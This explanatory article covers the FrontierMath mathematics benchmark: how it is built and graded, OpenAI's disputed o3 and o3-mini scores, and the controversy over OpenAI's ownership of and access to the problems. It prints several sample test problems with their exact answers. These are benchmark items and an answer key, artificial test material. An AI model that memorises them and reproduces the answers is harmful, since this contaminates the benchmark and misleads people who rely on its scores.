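# FrontierMath as a target in AI model launches

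## What is FrontierMath and how is it scored?

FrontierMath is a fixed set of advanced mathematics problems with known answers that researchers use as a benchmark to compare AI models. Nearly all of the problems are secret. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks progress in AI, released the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for the work. A month later, OpenAI quoted a FrontierMath result when it announced a new model. Other developers followed with their own launch scores, the benchmark results a company quotes when it announces a model. Some critics have since argued that the benchmark helped to speed up AI development. How informative the scores are depends on the problems and how they are graded.

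### Why the older tests had run out

In 2024 the usual mathematics tests for language models were GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains problems from high-school competitions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the September announcement of its o1 model, reported that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, compared with 60.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that the best models did so well on both tests that these were "no longer effective at differentiating models". This is usually called saturation. When two models score around 95%, the gap between them may come as much from a few badly worded questions as from any difference in ability.

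OpenAI turned instead to the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%, so the exam still separated the two models. But it left little room to measure further improvement, since o1 scored 93% when OpenAI let it make 1,000 attempts at each problem and picked among them with a learned scoring function.

A high score on a public test can also come from contamination, which happens when test problems or their answers get into the text used to train a model, much of which comes from the web. A contaminated model may be recalling an answer it could not have worked out, and nobody can tell from the score alone.

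### The release of November 2024

In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a test designed to avoid both troubles. More than 60 mathematicians, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and Fields Medal winners, wrote hundreds of problems for it. The subjects ranged from computational number theory to category theory, and a typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. Every problem had to be new and unpublished.

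Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed again and found an error rate of about 5%, which Besiroglu and colleagues thought comparable to that of other major benchmarks. That estimate was much too low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an audit that found errors in 42% of the problems.

Descriptions by two Fields medallists made the benchmark's reputation. Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging" and thought that in the near term, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them was to have a semi-expert such as a graduate student work on them, perhaps with an AI and plenty of algebra software. Timothy Gowers said they seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems. But both had looked at some of the research-level problems, which made up only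 about a quarter of the set at the time.

Epoch AI tested six models, giving them ample time to think and letting them write and run code, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* lists the scores: 2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini, and 0% for xAI's Grok-2 Beta. The order means very little, as the researchers cautioned, because with scores this low, one lucky answer can move a model up the ranking.

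When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it published five sample problems with their solutions and kept the rest private. Secrecy is a reasonable guard against accidental contamination, but it does less to prevent tuning on the benchmark, often called hill-climbing, in which a developer runs the test repeatedly while building a model and keeps the changes that raise the score, without training on the problems. One check on both is a holdout set, a part of the test that the developer cannot fully see. If a model does much better on the visible part than on the holdout, something besides mathematical ability is probably helping it. FrontierMath's holdout set consists of problems whose solutions are hidden from OpenAI, which owns the original 300 problems. The original set includes 50 of these holdout problems, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' conflict-of-interest statement.

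### One problem, from statement to answer

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* prints the five samples, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The second easiest, "Orbit counting of matrix tuples", concerns lists of four invertible 1000 × 1000 matrices of complex numbers, A₁ to A₄. The conditions are these:

- Each matrix is its own inverse, so Aᵢ² = I, where I is the identity matrix.
- For the pairs (1,2), (2,4) and (4,3), which the statement picks out by a rule about multiples of 5, AᵢAⱼAᵢ⁻¹Aⱼ⁻¹ = AⱼAᵢ.
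- All other pairs commute: AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ.

Two lists count as the same if one change of basis turns the first into the second. How many different lists are there?

A solver can make sense of the conditions by recognising them as the rules for swapping neighbours in a row of five objects. Each of the four possible swaps undoes itself. Two swaps with no object in common give the same result in either order. Two swaps that share an object, done alternately three times each, return every object to its original place. Since each matrix is its own inverse, the second condition amounts to (AᵢAⱼ)³ = I, and the four matrices, taken in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, satisfy the same rules as the swaps. So each list of four matrices is a way of letting the 120 rearrangements of five objects (the group S₅) act on a 1,000-dimensional space, which mathematicians call a representation of S₅. A change of basis only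 describes the same representation in different coordinates.

From here the solver can use textbook theory. Every representation of S₅ splits, in essentially one way, into irreducible pieces, and there are seven kinds of piece, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The question has become one of counting: in how many ways can 1,000 be a sum of 1s, 4s, 5s and 6s, if the 1s, 4s and 5s each come in two kinds? That number is the coefficient of t¹⁰⁰⁰ in the power series of

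1 / [(1 − t)² (1 − t⁴)² (1 − t⁵)² (1 − t⁶)].

A few lines of code give 625,243,878,951. A model that submits this number gets the point.

The printed statement contains a small error. Its rule applies to ordered pairs, so it exempts (1,2) from commuting but not (2,1). A solver who followed it literally would deduce that all four matrices are equal, which leaves 1,001 different lists. Epoch AI's solution is plainly written for unordered pairs, and an answer of 1,001 would receive no credit.

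### Why every answer is a single object

The grading program checks only whether the submitted answer, usually a whole number but sometimes a matrix or a symbolic expression, matches the known solution, and it ignores the reasoning. This makes a benchmark of several hundred problems practical. In a survey of AI and mathematics, Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who wrote problems for FrontierMath's hardest tier, compares it with First Proof, a project in which people check whole proofs. First Proof works in batches of ten problems because the checking takes so much time (He, 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50*).

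Because a program grades the answers, authors have to shape each problem so that it has a single answer. Another of the samples asks for a polynomial of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The interesting result is that only the rescaled and shifted versions of a Chebyshev polynomial work. To narrow this family to one polynomial, the author also requires it to be odd and monic, with real coefficients and a linear coefficient of −19. The problem asks for the value of that polynomial at 19, which is 1876572071974094803391179.

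FrontierMath problems are meant to be "guessproof", which Besiroglu and colleagues define as a less than 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematical work. Reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts. For the hardest tier, He recalls, the answer had to be one exact number of at least 20 digits or so.

A long answer rules out blind guessing, but a model can still reach it with an incomplete argument. In a third sample problem, about a sequence of integers and a property that holds only for certain primes, the answer is 9811. The solution first finds a condition under which the property holds, and 9811 is the only prime of the required form that meets it. It then has to show that no smaller prime could work in some other way. A model that skipped this second step would still be marked correct. The FrontierMath paper, quoted by Live Science, reports that on one problem a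 model had got right, a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess. It adds that scores near zero showed such shortcuts failing on nearly all the other problems, but high scores don't offer that reassurance.

### How Epoch AI runs the test

Epoch AI evaluates most models itself, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reproduces the instructions that each model receives. The model may think in writing for as long as its budget lasts, and it has two tools. One runs Python code, with standard mathematical libraries, for up to 30 seconds at a time. Nothing carries over between runs, so the model has to redefine its variables each time. The other tool submits the answer as a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and must return the required object within 30 seconds. For the matrix problem, the function could either return 625243878951 directly or compute the coefficient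 when it runs.

The budget is 1,000,000 tokens, counting both input and output. Tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that language models read and write. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message, and if it exceeds 1,000,000, the conversation ends even if it hasn't answered. A correct answer earns one point. There is no partial credit, so a model that found the whole argument about S₅ but made a mistake in the final sum would score zero, the same as one that gave no answer.

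Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reasonably concludes that the scores reflect the ability to do mathematics with a computer rather than with pen and paper. For example, the last step of the matrix problem is trivial for a program but very tedious for a person.

The tools, token limit and method of submission make up the scaffold, the software around a model during a test. The same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another, so a score means little unless the reader knows which scaffold was used. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised its own scaffold's token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were running out more and more often, then reran only a selection of recent strong models. According to the same page, OpenAI used a different method for its own FrontierMath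 tests of o3 and o3-mini, which Epoch AI had no part in running. Three other models were at first available to outsiders only through a web page, so Epoch AI's staff pasted in the problems and graded the answers by hand, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Those models could also search the web.

### The tiers

The February 2025 version of the base set, Tiers 1-3, had 300 problems, ten of them public. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives their shares as 20%, 40% and 40%, compared with 25%, 50% and 25% in the November 2024 version. A model could therefore score 20% on the base set without solving anything beyond undergraduate level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now describes the top of the base set as "exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student"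 and uses the term research-level only for Tier 4.

Tier 4 followed in mid-2025 with 50 harder problems, two of them public. The contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, for fear that a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, and in May 2025 brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to finish the set. They came up with ten such problems. One participant, Ken Ono, watched the model solve what he considered a good PhD-level question in about ten minutes.

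Tier 4 scores were thus low in the first months partly because of how Epoch AI chose the problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that o4-mini itself had the best result in July 2025, at 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. With so few problems, small differences in Tier 4 scores are mostly noise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19% on Tier 4 with a standard error of 6 percentage points, compared with 38% and a standard error of 3 points on the base set.

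On 12 June 2026, after the audit, Epoch AI replaced the whole benchmark with a corrected version, v2, which has 295 problems in Tiers 1-3 and 43 in Tier 4. Scores on v2 are not directly comparable with scores on the original, v1.

### How long people expected it to last

He remembers a feeling at the launch that the benchmark would be safe for years and that machines would not score above 5%. He was recalling this almost two years later and had joined the project only for Tier 4, but his account fits what mathematicians were saying about AI more generally. In interviews with Epoch AI, Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years, and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that it would overtake people at research in about ten years. Both were talking about research, which is a harder test than FrontierMath, so they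 were not forecasting scores on the benchmark.

People who did forecast scores expected faster progress. The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked 421 people what the best FrontierMath result would be at the end of 2025. Their median answer was 40%, and Epoch AI reported an actual result of 40.7%. The survey had an advantage over the launch audience because its organisers updated the reference score from 2% to 24% after OpenAI announced o3. Most respondents also expected AI to advance very quickly.

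At a competition at MIT, eight teams of strong undergraduates and subject experts had four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19%, o4-mini solved 22%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. Epoch AI adjusted for the easier mix of problems in the full benchmark and estimated the human level at between 30% and 50%, though it doubted the adjustment. It expected AI to be unambiguously above that range by the end of the year. The best model's score, 40.7%, was still within the range.

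By June 2026, FrontierMath was itself close to saturation. That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1-3 and 88% on Tier 4, whereas no model had scored more than 2% when the benchmark was released nineteen months earlier. The new scores are on v2, but its corrections cannot account for the rise, because repairing 42% of the problems could add at most 42 points.

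## What did OpenAI announce in December 2024, and did the 25% hold up?

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model the public could not yet use, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. No other model had passed 2%. In April 2025 OpenAI released a different model under the same name, which solved about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. Both figures can be right, because the two models differed and ran on different amounts of computing power. But in December OpenAI explained very little about how it got the higher figure, and many people who heard it misunderstood how hard the problems were.

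### The broadcast of 20 December

The announcement was the last of twelve daily product events. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began by saying that neither o3 nor the smaller o3-mini would launch that day, though safety researchers could apply to test them. Mark Chen, who led research, then presented the results. According to Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a transcript of the broadcast, o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Chen said many such tests were at or near saturation, so he turned to FrontierMath.

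He spent only a few sentences on FrontierMath, telling viewers that it was considered the toughest mathematical benchmark and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings." He then moved on to another benchmark.

"Test time" is when a trained model answers a question. OpenAI's o-series models first write out a long chain of reasoning. Galois' *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics* explains that each new step depends on an evaluation of the reasoning so far. A developer can use more computing power on a question by letting the chain run longer, or by generating many chains and choosing among their answers. Chen didn't say which of these OpenAI had done, how many attempts o3 made at each problem, or whether it could run code. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted the same day that the company had not explained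 how o3 worked.

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said online that OpenAI had used the version of the benchmark dated 26 November 2024, a comment TheZvi reproduces in *o3, Oh My*, a roundup of reactions. According to Epoch AI, that version has 180 problems. The 25.2% score is slightly odd, because 45 correct answers out of 180 would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%. Presumably OpenAI averaged several runs, but it could also have left some problems out.

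### The lower score on the same chart

OpenAI's chart showed o3's score as a bar in two shades of blue, which OpenAI didn't explain. The light part reached 25.2%. The dark part reached about 7%, as estimated by Zach Stein-Perlman, who summarised the announcement in *o3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He took the dark part to be the score from a single attempt, and so the one to compare with the previous record of 2%. If he was right, o3 scored three or four times the previous record under equal conditions, and the rest of the twelvefold increase came from extra computation. Coverage soon left out the lower figure. SiliconANGLE's report, for example, gives only the 25.2% and the 2%.

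Commentators guessed at the missing details. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* took the dark bar to be the best of six attempts and the light bar the best of 1,000. Those numbers match the ones for the other benchmark in the broadcast, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that the high-compute run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, or 57 million per puzzle. Nobody has published the equivalent details for FrontierMath, so the guess may be right but remains unconfirmed.

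OpenAI seems to have scored a single final answer to each problem, however many attempts the system made. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described the 25.2% as pass@1, meaning one submitted answer per problem. Stein-Perlman later added a correction that the light bar was not pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. If OpenAI had counted a problem as solved whenever any of 1,000 attempts was correct, 25% would be much less impressive, because someone who already knew the answer would have had to pick out the right attempt.

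A single submission can still have many attempts behind it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post passed on a rumour that o3 generated many separate solutions and submitted the most common answer. OpenAI used this kind of majority vote a month later in its charts for o3-mini, where shaded areas on the AIME results represented a vote among 64 attempts.

Majority voting should work well on FrontierMath. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 100 of 1,000 attempts and spreads the other 900 over hundreds of different wrong numbers. A single attempt has a 10% chance of being right, but a vote over all 1,000 picks the right answer because no wrong number appears as often. The answers are long and exact, which makes them hard to guess and also makes unrelated mistakes unlikely to agree. A mistake that the model repeats more often than the right answer would still win the vote. A score of 7% on single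 attempts and 25% after a vote would therefore be unsurprising, although OpenAI has never confirmed that this is what the bars meant.

### How people took the result

The people who built the benchmark were impressed. Besiroglu wrote that the result came about a year earlier than his median forecast, which was 25% for the end of 2025, with an 80% interval of 14% to 60%. He said o1-preview had scored only about 6%, even when Epoch AI gave it eight attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The next day he announced Tier 4.

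OpenAI's Noam Brown said he was most excited about the FrontierMath result, and thought that saturating tests like it would suggest AI was surpassing top human intelligence in certain domains. McAleese described the problems as "extremely difficult, well-established, held-out". The benchmark was then six weeks old. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper the same day acknowledging OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

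In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, David Matolcsi (2025), a former IMO silver medallist who worked at the European AI Office, recalls being "really freaked out" by the news. He asked Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, what he thought of it. Glazer was also shocked, and because of the 25% score he expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win a gold medal.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on computer-checked proofs, had told *Science* that if AI got anywhere on the FrontierMath dataset, it would be "game over for mathematicians". Then OpenAI announced a score of 25%. By late January, Buzzard felt that he had fallen for a trick and that the whole affair had been "just a publicity stunt", as he wrote in a discussion archived in *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025). When Jason Rute, an AI researcher, asked there whether anyone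 had apologised, Buzzard replied that he wasn't looking for an apology and found it "kind of funny".

Buzzard also had an objection that would apply to any FrontierMath score. In his view, finding a number is different from doing mathematics, where the job is to prove a theorem. Rute thought people were being much too hard on Epoch AI and expected the o3 result to more or less hold up under scrutiny, but he agreed with Buzzard about how Epoch AI had advertised the difficulty.

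### How hard were the problems?

In its launch text, Epoch AI presented FrontierMath as a step towards finding out whether AI systems have "research-level mathematical reasoning capabilities". In remarks quoted with the text, Tao thought the problems would resist AI for at least several years, and Gowers said that getting even one question right would be well beyond what AI could do at the time.

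Gowers can't have been describing the whole benchmark, because the best models had already solved 2% of it. On 21 December, the day after the o3 announcement, Glazer wrote that the easiest quarter of the problems were near the level of the IMO or a top undergraduate. He said Tao's and Gowers's remarks applied to the hardest research problems. Stein-Perlman, who had first called the problems "really hard", added a note to his summary saying that most were not as hard as he had thought. Rute complained that Epoch AI had made it sound as if all the problems were at research level or above.

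The mix matters a lot for a score of 25%. If the 180 problems followed the stated proportions of 25%, 50% and 25%, there were 45 in Tier 1, 90 in Tier 2 and 45 in Tier 3, and o3 solved about 45 in total. It could have done so in very different ways:

| | Tier 1 (45 problems) | Tier 2 (90 problems) | Tier 3 (45 problems) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest problems only | 45 solved | 0 | 0 | 45 (25%) |
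| Mostly easy, some graduate-level | 27 | 18 | 0 | 45 (25%) |
| Equally good at every level | 11 | 23 | 11 | 45 (25%) |

In the first two rows, the model solves no research problems. Some readers suspected that the first row was close to the truth because o3's score almost exactly matched the share of easy problems. That row can't be exactly right, because Glazer stated that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers, though he thought it probably still struggled with the hardest problems in Tier 3. Neither he nor OpenAI published scores by tier, so outsiders can't tell how far o3 was from the second row.

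Even the first row would have been a big advance. A model that solves 2% of the whole benchmark solves at most 8% of Tier 1, so models would have gone from failing at least 92% of the easiest problems to solving all of them within weeks. But that would show little about research, which was the subject of Buzzard's "game over" comment.

### o3-mini: 32% or 11%

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, so outsiders could now use one of the two models from the broadcast. In the release post, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, including more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems. OpenAI called these numbers provisional. The post's chart showed the results without tools, which were far lower. According to Matolcsi, o3-mini without tools reached 20% with eight tries at each problem.

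Epoch AI ran the same model in its own scaffold and got 11%. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, a mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath found it exhausting that a model could have two scores on the benchmark that differed threefold.

The scores also differed in how o3-mini's performance varied by tier. If o3-mini solved 32% of all problems and 28% of Tier 3, and Tier 3 was a quarter of the set, then it solved about 33% of the rest. That would mean it did almost as well on research problems as on undergraduate and graduate ones. When Epoch AI tested o3-mini at the medium setting, the model's success rate was much higher on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Matolcsi suspected that a similar share of problems at every level had turned out to be "unexpectedly idea-less and simple for the AI".

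His own experiments supported the same conclusion. He gave o3-mini problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian high-school competition that requires proofs, and judged it to be about as good as the country's best eighth-grader. As far as he knew, it couldn't solve a single recent IMO problem. However often he tried, it also failed to solve a problem about whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive integers so that it visits each one exactly once and makes a jump of each positive integer length exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils, four of them ninth-graders, had solved it that December. So o3-mini was nowhere near Glazer's easy gold medal, despite having a higher FrontierMath score than the o3 in the broadcast.

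But Matolcsi had used the ordinary chat window, with at most a few tries per problem, and he became more cautious after Glazer replied in the comments. Glazer had the written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run. He reported that it was an extremely long internal dialogue in which the model did a pretty good job of catching its own errors and backtracking until it found a path it was confident in. OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users could. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from it.

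This is the best outside evidence that the high scores were real, in the sense that a model worked through the problems at length. Someone who didn't work for OpenAI and knew the problems better than almost anyone had read the working. It doesn't show whether OpenAI had tuned the model on the benchmark beforehand. Glazer also admitted that Epoch AI didn't know exactly what the higher scores meant. They could reflect some combination of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting.

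### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released o3 in mid-April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its results on 18 April and put the model at around 10%, less than half of the December figure. A TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana said OpenAI hadn't necessarily lied, since the lower score on its December chart was in line with Epoch AI's result. The article also reported that o3-mini at its highest setting did better on FrontierMath than the released o3.

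These are the main results, all on v1 of the benchmark:

| Model | Tested by | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | OpenAI | "Aggressive" test-time settings | 25.2% |
| o3, December 2024 | OpenAI | Not explained (dark bar) | About 7% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Python tool, first attempt | Over 32% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No tools, eight tries | 20% |
| o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's scaffold | 11% |
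| o3, April 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's scaffold | About 10% |

The small, cheap o3-mini beat the December version of o3 in OpenAI's tests and the April version in Epoch AI's. A buyer comparing o3-mini with o3 would have learned very little from the headline scores, because test conditions could change a score by 20 points.

### Why the scores differ

Epoch AI suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. Other sources gave another reason, that the model itself had changed.

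The best-documented change is to the o3 model itself. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the one in December, and that OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and product use. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said on a livestream that the production model was better suited to real-world use and cheaper and faster to run, and that its benchmark results might differ as a result.

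ARC Prize tested both versions, so its results give a rough idea of how much difference this made. The December model scored 76% on ARC-AGI's first version with low compute and 88% with high compute. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a meaningful score. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI's claims, concluded in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* that the public model was a long way from what OpenAI had advertised. Some of the drop may come from a difference in training, because OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles but had not directly trained the released one on them.

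OpenAI's use of more compute is also well documented, although nobody has published the amount. Chen mentioned aggressive settings in the broadcast, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 did not offer the December level of test-time compute, and Glazer saw very long reasoning from o3-mini. Epoch AI presumably allowed only 100,000 tokens when it tested o3, since its later limit of 1,000,000 was a tenfold increase. If OpenAI used roughly as many tokens on a FrontierMath problem as on an ARC-AGI puzzle, that would be several hundred times Epoch AI's limit.

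The evidence that OpenAI used a stronger scaffold is only indirect. Epoch AI's scaffold also has a Python tool, so that can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI did have an internal scaffold that could make a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% with a publicly available scaffold and 61% with its own internal tools. If OpenAI used a similar scaffold on FrontierMath, it hasn't published a description.

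The remaining possible explanation is that the problems differed. OpenAI tested o3 on the 180 problems of November 2024, and Epoch AI used 290 from the February 2025 version. The newer version was nominally harder, with 40% of its problems at research level, up from 25%. This would have lowered scores somewhat, but it can't account for most of the gap. If o3 did as well as before within each tier, the new mix would have lowered its score from 25% to 20% at worst, and only if it had solved no research problems. If the newer version kept all the old problems and o3 failed all 110 extra ones, its 45 correct answers would still have given it 16%. The same assumption would lower o3-mini's score from 32% to 20%, but Epoch AI measured 11%.

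Compute probably explains most of the difference in o3-mini's scores, and the scaffold some of it, since nobody has documented a change of model there. For o3, the change of model and the cut in compute happened together, and the published results don't show how much each mattered. OpenAI never released the December version, so nobody outside the company could repeat the 25% run. Gemini 3 Pro, a public model, later scored 38% in Epoch AI's own test on the same 290 problems, under the larger token limit.

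## What did OpenAI own, and when was this disclosed?

OpenAI could run its own tests of o3 on FrontierMath because it had a copy of the benchmark. It had commissioned the problems, owned them and could read the solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day of the o3 announcement. It did not explain OpenAI's ownership and access until January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly.

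### From the pilot to the footnote

Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, provided the first funding, which paid for a pilot. An adviser on the pilot later recalled recommending research-level problems because the team was concentrating on olympiad problems. For the full benchmark, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and chose OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI ordered 300 problems.

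Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives dollar figures for most donations, including $70,000 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025. It gives no figures for Epoch AI's work for OpenAI or any other client. Contributors received roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, so 300 problems would have cost roughly $90,000 to $300,000 in contributor fees, before salaries and reviewing.

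Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November release, didn't have permission in time, and released the benchmark anyway. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper don't mention OpenAI. OpenAI gave permission about six weeks after the release, and Epoch AI posted the fifth version about seven hours before the o3 broadcast. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes that version's new footnote in full: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

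The word "support" was vague. A reader of the footnote would not have learned that OpenAI owned the problems, or that it had the answers to a test on which it would soon report a record score.

### The complaint of January 2025

In mid-January a contractor posting as "meemi" wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and that many of the people working on it didn't know. The mathematicians had signed nondisclosure agreements about the problems. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, most of them believed their work would stay private and only Epoch AI would use it.

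They had reason to believe this. Epoch AI had told them not to email about the problems or write them up in Overleaf, a shared online editor, in case the text leaked. The press had reported in November that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. Meanwhile, Epoch AI was giving the problems and solutions to OpenAI.

meemi's post included two second-hand claims. The first, that OpenAI had the problems and answers, was true. The second was that OpenAI used them for validation, meaning to check its models during development. OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. meemi then wrote that, if he was right, it had been wrong to spread the rumour.

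Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the same thread. The Decoder reported that he admitted Epoch AI should have pushed for more openness about OpenAI's role, especially towards the mathematicians. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to much of the data. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the project, but it hadn't done so systematically or named the lab.

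The general press soon covered the story. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and how much of a competitive advantage those arrangements had given OpenAI. When the article was published, OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it had used its access in training o3.

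By 24 January Epoch AI had published a formal clarification setting out most of the terms. It also corrected a misunderstanding about the contract, which Epoch AI wrote "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was the sponsor. So the contract explains why nobody heard OpenAI's name before December, but not why many contributors never heard that there was a corporate sponsor.

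It also doesn't obviously explain Epoch AI's silence in the month after 20 December. By then Epoch AI could discuss the partnership publicly, but it acknowledged that it still hadn't explained who owned the problems and who could see them. It gave no contractual reason for this. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch AI not to tell anyone about the funding, which puts slightly too much of the blame on OpenAI. OpenAI insisted on controlling when its name became public, and Epoch AI agreed, but the rest of the silence seems to have been Epoch AI's own doing.

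Some commenters guessed that Epoch AI had kept quiet because mathematicians would have refused to work for OpenAI. A more charitable guess, from meemi, was that the staff who recruited the mathematicians may not have been the ones who negotiated the contract.

### What the contract allowed

OpenAI owns all 300 problems in the original base set, an arrangement Epoch AI described as typical of commissioned work. OpenAI is allowed to see every problem statement, and every solution except those to 50 holdout problems.

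Epoch AI is free to test any model on the set and publish the results. This freedom let it publish a score for the released o3 far below the one its sponsor, OpenAI, had announced.

Epoch AI may not share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing, so another developer can't get a copy to run in-house, as OpenAI did for o3. However, when Epoch AI tests a Google model through Google's own service, the text of each problem passes through Google's servers. Google would have to find the problems in its logs, and it still wouldn't have the solutions.

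OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4. It has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, and Epoch AI withholds both for the other 20. OpenAI therefore has the solutions to 58% of the private Tier 4 problems, compared with 83% of the base set.

| Problems in v1 | OpenAI has the statements | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base set, 250 problems | Yes | Yes |
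| Base set, 50 holdout problems | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, 28 problems | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, 20 holdout problems | No | No |

The statements in the last row are strictly unseen only until Epoch AI first tests an OpenAI model on them, because any such test requires Epoch to send them to OpenAI's servers.

Epoch AI calls the 290 unpublished problems of the base set "frontiermath-2025-02-28-private", and its published scores normally cover all of them. "Private" here means only that the public can't see the problems. OpenAI has the solutions to most of them, so a score on the private set is not a score on the holdout.

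### The promise not to train

In his reply on LessWrong, Besiroglu said that Epoch AI had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that "these materials will not be used in model training". Epoch AI left this promise out of its formal clarification.

Several people urged Epoch AI to get OpenAI to put in writing its promise not to train on the data. One contributor doubted that this would be very reassuring, asking how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept the promise and noting that people often train on data without noticing. Someone replied that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to greater legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that the company had broken it. That seems right, though it would deter deliberate training more than accidental training.

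The promise's wording is a bigger problem than the fact that it was verbal, because a ban on training doesn't cover tuning on the benchmark. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, gives a more specific example. A developer could build a second model that grades each step of the first model's reasoning, and use FrontierMath to test whether the grades are accurate. The benchmark would then have helped to build the system, even though none of its problems entered the training data. The post argues only that a verbal promise not to train was too weak to rule this out, and doesn't claim that OpenAI did it.

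### The unfinished holdout

Besiroglu wrote in the same reply that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. As a further safeguard, he cited a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen and that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". His wording implied that the set existed.

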